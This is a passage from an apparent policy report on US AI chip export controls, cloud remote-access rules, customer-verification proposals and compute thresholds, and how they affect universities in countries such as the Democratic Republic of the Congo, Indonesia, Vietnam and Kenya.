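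Singapore's government responded within a day. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reported that Singapore's digital and trade ministries were studying the details, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reported that they were consulting affected companies. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that Singapore does not condone companies using their links to it to break other countries' laws. The statement defended the country's reputation but did not criticize the rule. Public reactions from the governments of Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil are hard to find, so it is unclear whether any of them has raised its universities' position with Washington.

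### One server, four cities

Suppose that in December 2026 a public university with no foreign parent orders one server with eight H100s for medical imaging. The server has a combined TPP of about 127,000, roughly 1% of the threshold for the remote-access control.

A dealer would need a licence to ship the server to Kinshasa, because the Democratic Republic of the Congo is in Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo. BIS refuses such applications by default. The January policy does not change this, because it covers only China and Macau, and the small-order exception never applied to embargoed countries. The control depends on the destination, so an American university or charity would also need a licence to put the same server in its own Kinshasa office. Most dealers would probably decline the order without applying.

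Vietnam has been under the licence requirement since November 2023 because it is on the D:1 list. In June 2026 its government was still asking the United States to remove it from the D:1 and D:3 lists, according to *Việt Nam muốn Mỹ chấm dứt điều tra Mục 301* (2026), published by Sputnik Việt Nam, a Russian state outlet. The chip rules don't use D:3, so only D:1 matters here. Unless Washington has since agreed, a dealer selling controlled chips to a university in Hanoi must apply for a licence. The presumption of denial covers only Macau, the embargoed countries and organisations based in them, so the application has a real chance of approval. The university is more likely to have trouble finding a dealer who will do the paperwork for one machine.

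An order from Jakarta needed no licence in practice until 19 November 2026, but it needs one now. BIS added Indonesia because of diversion, so the application will probably need to show where the server will be kept, who will have access to it and what will happen to it when the project ends. A server that was already on its way when the rule took effect may still enter under a 30-day grace period if it meets the conditions. The university could also rent H100s from an American company's data centre in Indonesia.

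Kenya is in none of the restricted groups, so the dealer can ship the server to Nairobi without a licence. The dealer still has to check that the buyer has no parent organisation in an embargoed country and does not intend to pass the machine on. For an established public university, both checks should be quick.

The table follows the same order under each version of the rules, with Beijing for comparison.

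| Destination | October 2022 | From November 2023 | Diffusion Rule, as written | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Licence, denial presumed | Licence, denial presumed | Licence, denial presumed | Licence, case by case if the exporter meets the January conditions |
| Kinshasa | No licence | Licence, denial presumed | Licence, denial presumed | Licence, denial presumed |
| Hanoi | No licence | Licence | Exempt as a small order | Licence |
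| Jakarta | No licence | No licence | Exempt as a small order | Licence |
| Nairobi | No licence | No licence | Exempt as a small order | No licence |

### Graphics cards and universities

Many academics work on gaming cards, which the rules restrict less than data-centre chips. In October 2023 BIS exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that the manufacturer neither designs nor markets for data centres. The RTX 3090, one of the most common cards in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, has a TPP of about 2,300, so the chip rules do not restrict its sale to Hanoi, Jakarta or Kinshasa.

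Nvidia's fastest gaming cards exceed the limit, with a TPP of about 5,300 for the RTX 4090 and about 6,700 for the RTX 5090. For cards like these, BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter notifies BIS before shipping to Macau or an embargoed country, and BIS has 25 days to object. BIS applied the same restrictions to buyers headquartered in those places, wherever the buyers are. A rule of April 2024, summarised in Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*, added a companion exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, which requires no notice for less sensitive destinations. Neither exception is on Gayed's list of those BIS deleted in November 2026. An RTX 5090 for Hanoi should therefore need no licence application, and one for Kinshasa should need only a notification. A dealer shipping to Jakarta would want to confirm that Advanced Computing Authorized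 also covers the five newly added countries.

These exceptions have limits even where they apply. Nvidia chose to make a slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP just below 4,800, instead of relying on BIS not to object. Gaming cards also have much less memory than data-centre chips, with 24 gigabytes on an RTX 3090 against 80 on an H100. A group can use gaming cards to fine-tune a small language model or train an image classifier, but it will struggle with models too large for their memory.

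The chip rules contain no exemption for universities. BIS classifies the chip, the destination and the owner, and a public university has the same status as a trading company at the same address. American export law has a fundamental research exclusion, which leaves technology and software outside the controls if they come from research that scientists intend to publish. An American scientist can therefore send code, methods and results to a colleague in Kinshasa, but the exclusion does not cover hardware.

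## What would customer checks at cloud providers ask of a foreign researcher?

A university that cannot import an AI server can often rent the same chips over the internet. US export rules hardly applied to such rentals until 19 November 2026, when they began to cover some large-scale ones. Officials and researchers have also proposed checks that would affect many more customers.

### Renting was not exporting

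In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether export rules covered cloud computing, where customers store data or run programs on someone else's machines. BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion, a letter interpreting the agency's rules, that providing computing capacity is a service the rules don't cover. The chip stays in the data centre, and the customer receives only the results of a calculation. If a customer uses the rented machine to send controlled software abroad, the customer, not the provider, is the exporter.

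*Exporting into the Cloud*, a note on the opinion by the law firm Kelley Drye, reports that BIS considered whether a provider must ask about a customer's nationality. If the service needs no licence, the customer's nationality doesn't affect whether the provider may offer it, so the opinion gave providers little reason to ask.

BIS repeated its position for cloud software in a 2014 opinion (BIS) about users who ran a program on the provider's server without downloading it. But providers remained responsible for what they knew about a customer, as the lawyer DeButts (2014) noted in a summary of the opinions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013) adds that Treasury sanctions, a separate body of law, might still block services to embargoed destinations. An Iranian researcher therefore gained little from the BIS opinions, because American companies may not sell most services to Iran.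 In May 2025 BIS also warned that a provider might need a licence if it knew it was helping a Chinese customer train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

Apart from those exceptions, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could lawfully rent a thousand of them in Malaysia, as could a Congolese or Sudanese university with the money.

### The 2024 proposal to identify every foreign customer

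The first plan for customer checks was a response to hacking, not to AI. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. It was meant to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names, attacking from them and vanishing before investigators arrived. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a requirement that providers report foreign customers who trained very large models.

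Commerce combined the two in a proposed rule in January 2024. A provider would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and the internet addresses used to access the account. For an organisation, it would also have recorded the beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control it. The provider would have had to verify the customer's identity, keep the records for two years after the account closed, and make its foreign resellers do the same. The rule set no minimum size and the 2021 order covered free trials, so a student in Accra trying a rented GPU for an afternoon would have gone through the same check as a bank. The rule might also have covered Google Colab, the free service that some of the African data scientists in Tsado and Lee's analysis relied on.

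American customers had an easier time under the proposal. A provider needed only enough information to establish that they were American.

The reporting duty was much narrower. A provider would have had to tell Commerce within 15 days when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking. It would have reported the customer's identity, the expected size of the training run and the customer's security practices. Biden's order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which would take a thousand H100s more than three years at full speed. No university laboratory in any of the three country groups trains at that scale.

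Commerce took comments until 29 April 2024. Cloud companies and their trade associations objected that the checks would be expensive and would send foreign customers to rivals abroad. Privacy advocates objected that ordinary people could no longer rent a server without identifying themselves. Both complaints concerned the identity checks, which would have covered everyone, much more than the reports, which would have covered almost no one.

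Commerce had not finalized the rule when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back, which removed the main legal basis for the training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the identity checks still have a legal basis, though they appear to remain only a proposal. The November 2026 rule relies on export law instead.

### Checks only above a threshold

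In October 2023, the policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a different design in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. It adapts the checks banks must make to know whose money they handle, and applies them only to customers who rent a great deal of computing power. The government would set a compute threshold high enough to exclude developers who do not work on the most advanced models, and would adjust it as technology changed. Providers would verify customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers. Researchers below the threshold would face no new checks, whatever their country.

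Egan and Heim also argue that renting out computing power allows finer control than selling chips, because a government can limit how much a customer uses. Export controls could then become more targeted. For researchers outside allied countries, this is the most attractive part of the proposal, because it offers customer checks as a possible alternative to blunt restrictions on hardware.

A customer can avoid the threshold by splitting work across several accounts or providers and staying under the limit on each. A provider can link accounts to one customer only if it knows something about who holds them, and linking them across providers requires someone to compare the providers' records. To work against determined evaders, the threshold would probably need light identity checks below it. Card payments already provide some identity information, though a front company can also hold a card.

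### The House bill and the January conditions

Congress has tried to overturn the 2009 position by statute. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to a listed chip much as it controls the chip's shipment. The House passed a version in September 2024, which went no further, and another in January 2026, which went to the Senate but has not become law. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) still listed the bill as upcoming legislation in *No Red Flags*, an industry newsletter article of 4 December. If it has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to start again.

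The Act would authorise BIS to write rules but would not itself require checks on researchers, so its effect on a university would depend on those rules. It may matter most for data centres inside the United States, which the export rules do not easily cover. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres there and use them from abroad.

Customer checks became a condition of chip sales to China in January 2026. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users who are in any of eight places, including China, Iran and Russia, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of them. According to the Federal Register text, BIS and the other reviewing agencies use this information to decide on the licence.

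Under the condition, a Chinese cloud company checks an academic at a Chinese university, and an American agency may see the result. A university that plans to rent H200s from an importing company could be named in the importer's licence application. The rule's wording fits a data centre with a few known tenants better than a public cloud, where thousands of users sign up after the chips arrive. A Congolese researcher who rented from the same Chinese company would not have to be on the list, because the Democratic Republic of the Congo is not one of the eight places.

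### The rule in force since November 2026

The new section of the export regulations, 15 C.F.R. § 744.24, formally leaves the 2009 opinion in place, so renting out a chip is still not an export. BIS controls the shipment of the chip to the data centre, and whether that shipment needs a licence now depends on who will rent the chip. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says this materially narrows the old exemption without entirely overturning it.

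Suppose a server manufacturer sells controlled AI chips to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Apart from the separate licence now required for exports to Malaysia, the manufacturer works through these questions.

The licence requirement applies if the seller has "knowledge" at the time of the sale that the data centre will serve certain customers on a large scale. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer awareness from a deliberate failure to look. BIS also requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including on indirect ownership. A manufacturer cannot safely avoid the rule by asking nothing, so it will ask the data centre who its tenants are, and the data centre will ask the tenants who owns them.

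The test is whether a customer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country (Country Group D:5). BIS already applied this test to chip purchases, which is why Crowell & Moring had advised exporters to trace customers' beneficial ownership. The November rule extends it to organisations that rent chips.

The requirement applies only if the data centre provides such customers with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster explains that the total counts chips in a single data centre or across "linked data centers", sites networked to share work and copy data as one system, so a provider cannot stay under the limit by spreading a Chinese tenant over several linked buildings. The firm suggests that providers with several sites consider separating the computing that serves embargoed-country customers from the rest. That advice makes sense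 only if the total may combine the use of all such customers.

If the total does combine customers, a small laboratory's rental counts toward the same limit as a large technology company's. Eight H100s take up about 1% of the allowance, so about 95 laboratories renting that many could fill it. More likely, one large Chinese customer would already have used most of the allowance when a laboratory in Kinshasa applied. The laboratory's eight chips might then take the provider over the limit, and the provider would need a licence or have to turn someone away.

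Two features of the rule prevent easy evasion. It covers later changes of use, so a data centre that starts with Indonesian tenants and then takes on a large Chinese one needs a licence at that point, even if it was not party to the original sale. It also applies however little American content a product contains, so a controlled chip is still covered when it is put inside a foreign-made server.

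BIS reviews applications case by case, which is more generous than its presumption of refusal for chip shipments to Kinshasa. It exempts one use at any scale, the "commercial recommender systems" that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these do not pose the same national security threat. It mentions no equivalent exemption for research in its summary of the rule.

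Data centres that were already serving embargoed-country customers above the limit have from 19 November 2026 until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face unspecified "future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster finds the scope of this provision unclear, including how it fits with the recommender exemption, and calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of past arrangements contestable. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and the firm suggests raising the limit and how amounts are added up. Universities abroad can also comment, and few others have a reason to raise the situation of small academic users.

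### Is a university a company?

Whether the rule applies to universities depends partly on whether it covers companies or entities. BIS's summary refers to "companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau", but its description of the operative paragraph refers to "an entity" headquartered there. Law firms have used both words.

Until BIS says otherwise, a careful provider will treat a university in an embargoed country as covered by the rule. A university is clearly an entity, and BIS has for years put universities, including the Harbin Institute of Technology, on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. A lawyer could argue from the narrower word "company" that universities fall outside the rule, since a public university is not a company in ordinary English and usually has no "ultimate parent company". That argument is weak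 because it would let a Chinese defence university rent computing power that a Chinese toy manufacturer could not, which is hard to reconcile with BIS's stated concern about military and intelligence uses of AI.

The rule is less clear about individuals, because it does not mention citizenship in describing whom it covers and a person has no headquarters. A Chinese doctoral student at the University of Nairobi who rents chips for university work is using them for a Kenyan institution. A freelance data scientist living in Khartoum is harder to classify. A provider would probably go by the billing address, as though the person were a company registered there.

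### Signing up from Kinshasa, Jakarta and Nairobi

The public university that wants eight H100s for medical imaging might instead rent them for a month. In that case, the locations of both the university and the chips matter.

The researcher in Kinshasa opens an account with an American provider and enters a Congolese billing address. The provider will usually compare the name with the Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions lists, and an ordinary university should pass. US sanctions on the Democratic Republic of the Congo target particular people and groups, so American companies may generally sell services there. If the chips are in Virginia, no chip is being exported and § 744.24 should not apply. If they are in Frankfurt, the university's use counts toward the provider's limit, but eight chips will need a licence only if the provider is near or over it. In nearly every case, then, the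 researcher may lawfully rent a machine that the university has almost no chance of importing.

A provider would probably turn away a researcher in Tehran on seeing the billing address, because of the wider sanctions on Iran. A researcher in Beijing faces the same rule as the one in Kinshasa, but it is harder on them in practice because Chinese companies are by far the most likely customers to have used up a provider's allowance.

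The university in Jakarta has no parent in an embargoed country, so its use does not count toward the limit. It could rent eight hundred H100s without triggering § 744.24, although the same rule now requires a licence to ship it one server. The researcher may have to confirm who owns the university, which is easy for a public institution. Supply is more likely to be the difficulty. Nanos and colleagues cite press reports that Nvidia has asked the firms that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. An Indonesian researcher whose data must stay in the country, as hospital records may have to, could therefore find fewer machines to rent, while a team that can use a foreign data centre would be less affected.

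The researcher in Nairobi has the simplest case, with the same ownership question and the same short answer. Cases involving Chinese partners are more complicated. The Chinese Academy of Sciences supports the Sino-Africa Joint Research Centre, on a Kenyan university campus. Funding is not ownership, so the centre should pass if it belongs to the university. But the provider has to establish who owns it, and the sign-up form may have no place to explain this. Xiamen University's Malaysian campus has a Chinese parent, so it probably falls under the rule for rentals as well as the one for purchases.

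The table sets the rule in force beside the two earlier proposals, for a rental of eight H100s.

| University in | Rule in force since November 2026 | 2024 Commerce proposal | Egan and Heim's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinshasa | Ownership check; use outside the United States counts toward the provider's limit | Full identity record | No check |
| Jakarta | Ownership check; use does not count | Full identity record | No check |
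| Nairobi | Ownership check; use does not count | Full identity record | No check |

The 2024 proposal would have treated all three universities the same and required the most from each. The rule in force requires less information, but its outcome depends on the country of the headquarters. On paper, only Egan and Heim's scheme would place no requirements on a laboratory of this size.

### Privacy, cost and nationality

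The privacy objection is stronger against the 2024 proposal than against the November rule now in force, which does not require providers to log where users connect from. Two years of such records would be sensitive for a Sudanese academic who documents abuses by an armed group, because a leak or a legal demand could expose the academic. Supporters can fairly reply that anyone who pays by card has already given the provider a name and address, but this does not apply to users of free services or to the login records. However, BIS's description of the November rule leaves open how much information amounts to robust due diligence, and a provider unsure how much is enough may collect more than a fixed list would have required.

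Compliance costs depend on the kind of provider. A company with 500 H100s in a single, unlinked data centre has about 7.9 million TPP. It could rent every chip to customers in embargoed countries and stay under the limit, so it should have little to check under § 744.24, though sanctions and the Entity List still apply. This is an advantage of setting the limit by data centre, and it addresses much of the complaint that small companies cannot afford compliance. Their suppliers may still ask them for assurances about tenants.

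At larger providers, the checks put small customers at a disadvantage, because an ownership check costs the provider roughly the same for a small account as for a large one. If a check takes three hours of staff time at $60 an hour, it costs $180, which is trivial for a tenant paying $100,000 a month but more than half the first month's revenue from a laboratory paying $300. These figures are only illustrative, but any roughly fixed cost takes a larger share of the revenue from a smaller account. A provider that wants to cut its checking costs therefore has reason to drop its smallest embargoed-country customers first, even though they use the least of its allowance.

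The rule depends on where an organisation has its headquarters, not on a person's citizenship, and critics who object to nationality as a proxy for risk have to account for this. A headquarters test is better than a citizenship test because it avoids penalising Chinese and Sudanese researchers who work at institutions elsewhere. It is still crude, because it puts a children's hospital in Port-au-Prince in the same class as a weapons institute in Beijing, while a malicious customer in a country outside the group passes if its paperwork is in order. BIS's best reply is that judging customers by purpose would be worse, since a provider cannot verify what a model is for without inspecting the work, and a dishonest customer can lie. Headquarters are easier to establish, and the limit exempts most small users anyway.

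That reply justifies a test by country but not this choice of countries. In January BIS asked about remote users from only eight places. Limiting the November headquarters test to those eight would still cover the Chinese companies that the rule is mainly about, and it would leave out the poorest embargoed countries. Chinese companies might then set up fronts in those countries, but the due diligence on indirect ownership is meant to catch fronts wherever they are.

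Egan and Heim suggested that customer checks could make export controls more precise. Their suggestion has had little effect so far, because the rule that introduced ownership checks for rented computing also widened the licence requirement for hardware.

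## Do compute thresholds leave ordinary research alone?

A compute threshold leaves small research teams alone only if it is far above the computing power they use. Egan and Heim proposed customer checks that would apply only above such a threshold. They saw little strategic risk in a few powerful chips, even in Chinese hands, because so few would add nothing to what Chinese developers could already do. Current thresholds do leave ordinary university projects alone, but a shared national cluster is much closer to them, and better algorithms give regulators a reason to lower them.

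### The thresholds and whom they bind

Most thresholds count the total FLOP used to train one model, however long the training takes. The remote-access limit and the cluster threshold in the 2023 US order instead measure capacity, the computing power available at one moment, regardless of how the customer uses it.

| Threshold | Where it appears | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
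| 10^26 FLOP | US executive order, October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | Developers; cloud providers under the 2024 proposal |
| 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Same order | Revoked January 2025 | Developers |
| 10^20 FLOP per second in one networked cluster | Same order | Revoked January 2025 | Cluster owners |
| 10^26 FLOP | AI Diffusion Rule's control on the weights of closed models | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 | Exporters of model weights |
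| 10^26 FLOP | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Developers |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | In force | Developers |
| 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines | In use, not legally binding | Developers |
| 12 million TPP | US remote-access rule | In force since November 2026 | Chip sellers, then data-centre operators |

California requires developers that use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model to publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties. The total for a model includes later fine-tuning, but someone who fine-tunes another developer's model has no duties unless their own computing passes 10^26 FLOP. A university can therefore adapt a very large open-weight model without coming under the law.

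The European Commission (2025) describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models, and the AI Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for counting a model as general-purpose at all. The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A general-purpose model must also generate language, or turn text into images or video, according to *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025), a summary by the law firm BCLP. A tumour classifier for medical scans would therefore normally fall outside the definition, however much computing power its training took.

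A laboratory in Nairobi comes under the AI Act's rules for these models only if it places one on the EU market, which it can do by uploading the weights to a public repository. Models built solely for scientific research are exempt. If the laboratory released a Swahili language model trained with more than 10^23 operations, it would need a policy on EU copyright law and a public summary of its training data. A free and open licence would remove most of the other requirements, including the duty to appoint a representative in the EU.

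### How long a laboratory would take to reach each line

Chips in real training runs spend much of their time waiting for data. If they run at 30% of peak speed, one H100 performs about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The remote-access limit is reached at 760 H100s, which together would perform about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, or 6 × 10^23 in a 30-day month, and take about 17 months to reach 10^25. At the 55% of peak that Malagon and colleagues assumed for a national model, they would take about nine months.

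| Training total | Four H100s | 100 H100s | 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 2.7 years | 39 days | 5 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 270 years | 11 years | 17 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2,700 years | 110 years | 14 years |

Four H100s running all year perform about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than half of the EU's lower threshold, about 1/270 of its upper threshold and about 1/2,700 of California's. Their combined TPP is roughly 63,000, or 0.5% of the remote-access limit.

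Few academics can use GPUs for a year at a time. The researchers Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed could typically use four GPUs for days at a time. Four H100s perform only about 7 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so a project of that size would need about 140 times as much compute to reach even 10^23 FLOP.

BCLP repeats the Commission's rule of thumb that it takes roughly 10^23 FLOP to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) on a large amount of data. That makes the 10^23 threshold sound closer to academic work than it is. Khandelwal and colleagues put a one-billion-parameter run at 18 days on four A100s, or at most 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, about a fiftieth of the threshold. The difference is in the amount of data. Training a language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for every token (word fragment) it reads, so a one-billion-parameter model reaches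 10^23 FLOP only after about 17 trillion tokens. Very few universities have a dataset that large.

Under a separate test for fine-tuning, the Commission presumes that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier cannot find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other, according to the law firm Freshfields. Four H100s would reach the smaller figure, 3.3 × 10^22, after eleven months of continuous work on one job, and 100 H100s would reach it after 13 days. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expected few modifications to pass the one-third threshold. That seems right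 for a single laboratory, since ordinary fine-tuning takes hours or days on a few chips. It is less certain for a national centre that retrains an open-weight model on a large collection of local-language text. If such a centre did pass the threshold, its new duties would cover only the modification.

### Newer chips fill the limit sooner

The remote-access limit is fixed in TPP, so users reach it with fewer chips in each new generation. Nvidia's B200, which data centres installed in large numbers in 2025, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. At that rating, users reach the limit with about 333 B200s.

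For teams that train with 16-bit numbers, Nvidia's B300, also from 2025, makes the limit stricter without any change in the rule. When a chip handles numbers of several lengths, BIS uses whichever length gives the highest TPP. The B300 is especially fast on 4-bit numbers, which developers use mainly to run finished models. Its 15,000 trillion operations per second times 4 gives a TPP of 60,000, so only 200 of them, or 25 eight-chip servers, reach the limit. But the B300 is no faster than the B200 on 16-bit numbers, so a team training in 16-bit gets about 60% as much work from 200 B300s as from 760 H100s.

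A server with eight B300s has a TPP of 480,000, or 4% of the limit, compared with 1% for one with eight H100s. That still leaves a single laboratory plenty of room, unless other customers from embargoed countries have already used up the provider's allowance.

The AI Act counts every floating-point operation equally, regardless of how many bits the numbers have. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a developer who trains in 8-bit reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold in about half the time, even though the chips and their TPP are the same.

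### Better algorithms push the lines down

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls a hundredfold in about two years and seven months, and four H100s running for a year could reach a capability that had required 10^26 FLOP less than four and a half years earlier. This extrapolation may overstate the gains for small teams, since some come from techniques that developers tune for very large runs. But even at threefold a year, the hundredfold fall would take only a little over four years.

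Frontier developers already train models below some of the thresholds. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. A 10^26 threshold meant to cover the most capable models would miss some of them.

How the regulator should respond depends on what the threshold is for. If it marks a fixed level of dangerous capability, it must fall as algorithms improve, and will eventually reach ordinary laboratories. If it is meant to identify the most advanced developers, it should follow the largest training runs, which few academics will ever approach. Egan and Heim wanted the threshold reassessed regularly so that it kept pace with training efficiency while sparing developers outside the frontier. Those aims are compatible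 while only a few companies can train dangerous models, but they conflict once a university can. Government would carry out the reassessment in consultation with industry, which would leave foreign universities without an obvious way to object.

Regulators have alternatives to lowering the threshold. The Commission can amend the threshold, but it can also designate an individual model as carrying systemic risk even if its training compute was below 10^25. A designation can cover one efficient model without affecting hundreds of weaker ones. California's revenue test similarly keeps the heaviest duties away from universities. For dangerous models that take little compute to train, Sastry and colleagues point to direct measurement of what a system can do. On their reasoning, a regulator worried about such a model should test models, because a threshold low enough to catch it would also cover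 a great deal of harmless work.

The case for lowering the remote-access limit is stronger than it looks from the number alone. BIS says it aims to prevent the use of chips at a level of computing power that can train or run advanced models. At 30% of peak performance, 760 H100s would complete a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP in about five months. Malagon and colleagues based that run size on DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the frontier at the end of 2024, and the same chips can now do more.

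### When universities share machines

Universities with little money often pool it to run one cluster. Training thresholds mostly don't affect such a cluster, because they count compute per model. If fifty groups each train a small model on it, their compute is not added together. Groups that train a model together do have their compute combined, and Freshfields notes that the consortium may itself be the provider under EU rules. Ten universities sharing 100 H100s could pass 10^23 operations in 39 days of training a joint regional language model.

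Capacity limits are riskier for shared facilities, partly because it is unclear whether the remote-access limit applies to each customer from an embargoed country or to all of them together. Suppose forty universities in such a country each rent twenty H100s from the same foreign data centre, 800 in all. If the limit applies to each customer, the universities are under it when they rent separately but over it when a national research cloud rents for all of them. If it applies to all such customers together, they are over it either way. BIS could treat the two arrangements alike by counting each final user of a research cloud separately, though a Chinese company might then pose as many small users.

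A university grid that sends each job to whichever campus has free chips could also count as a set of linked data centres, in which case the remote-access limit would apply to their combined chips. This matters only if the grid serves users headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country, so it would not affect a Kenyan grid for Kenyan universities. A Malaysian grid that gave much of its time to Chinese partners would have to track the combined total.

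The rescinded exception for small chip orders had a milder version of the problem. Its yearly allowance applied to each "ultimate consignee", the final recipient of the goods, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. A national centre buying for forty universities would therefore have had one allowance, instead of the forty available if each university had imported its own machines. That single allowance, about 1,700 H100s a year, was probably enough.

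Providers would be most likely to mistake a university for an AI company if they applied the threshold to customers' bills. Egan and Heim proposed to measure customers by total operations, which providers can calculate from the chip-hours they charge for. A central university computing service that pays for about 270 groups, each using four H100s all year, would accumulate 10^25 FLOP, as much as a company training one very large model. The provider could tell them apart by checking whether the chips all worked on one job, but not from the bill alone.

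### If the thresholds fell a hundredfold

A hundredfold cut is plausible, because regulators have already set capacity thresholds more than a hundredfold apart. The 2023 order's cluster threshold of 10^20 FLOP per second was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, while the remote-access limit is equivalent to about 760. The two served different purposes, however, since the order only required cluster owners to report to the government.

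| Line today | After a hundredfold cut | What would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | A national language model like the one Malagon and colleagues costed |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | A shared cluster of 100 H100s in 39 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | Four H100s in about ten days |
| 12 million TPP | 120,000 TPP | One server with eight H100s |

Lowering the EU's upper compute threshold would affect publicly funded national models first and those of university consortia next. A cut of a little over two thirds would cover the Brazilian or Mexican model that Malagon and colleagues describe, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at or above 10^23 FLOP, and possibly another 126. If the threshold fell to that level, the EU would presume systemic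 risk in nearly all of them, including many that nobody considers dangerous.

Individual laboratories would reach the lowest EU line, but the consequences would be modest. Most of their models are not general-purpose, and those that are would mainly need a copyright policy and a summary of training data. The cut to the remote-access limit would be far more serious, because exceeding the limit would require a licence. Even a tenfold cut would lower the limit to about 76 H100s or 20 B300s, the size of a departmental cluster. After a hundredfold cut, a hospital in Kinshasa that rented a single eight-H100 server in Frankfurt would exceed the limit on its own, and the provider would have to apply for a licence or refuse the customer. A university in Nairobi or Jakarta could still rent the same server, because its use does not count toward the limit.

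## What security do the controls buy?

The licences and ownership checks justify the burden they place on researchers only if they make dangerous uses of AI slower or harder. Nearly all the evidence on whether they do concerns China, and it is hard to apply to a university in Hanoi or Kinshasa.

### The case for the controls

In the November 2026 rule, BIS argues that computing power on the scale of a large data centre can train and run models that support military and intelligence work. Its examples are weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, the theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation". According to BIS's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so it reflects national security officials' priorities as much as a trade agency's.

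Officials in Washington can limit the chips available to a foreign intelligence service, even though they cannot see what it does with a model. A service that wanted to search a million computers for weaknesses would need chips to run the model every day, long after training had finished. Controls therefore keep some of their value even after a rival has trained or copied a good model.

Some people support the controls because they worry more about accidents than about China. A lead of a year, rather than a month, would let the leading developers hold back a model for months to test and repair it without a less careful rival overtaking them. This argument works only if the leaders spend the extra time on safety, which export rules do not require. The leading American companies are also racing each other, and a lead over China does not relieve that pressure.

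Controls may also give the United States leverage over very large training runs. A government that can refuse chips can ask for something in return, such as protection against theft or tests before release. However, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Congress can regulate those five companies directly, so export controls add leverage mainly over the owners of the rest.

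### The January 2026 relaxation

In January 2026, BIS also used American leadership in AI to justify selling more chips to China, calling case-by-case review of H200-class chips necessary to secure the benefits of that leadership. It intended its conditions on sales to stop China's computing capabilities from overtaking those of the United States and to protect American buyers' supply. Capping sales at half of what American users buy could preserve a lead, but it would do little to keep chips from the Chinese military, because most weapons work would need far fewer.

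The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the January rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. But Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, puts deliveries of H200s to mainland China at about 40,000 by November.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), asks what end state the United States wants from its controls and how it should measure success. Much of the dispute over whether the controls work comes from disagreement on these questions. People who expect the controls to keep restricted chips out of China altogether can point to a clear failure, while those who expect them to leave China with less computing power than it would otherwise have can point to a fair amount of success.

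### How far behind is China in computing power?

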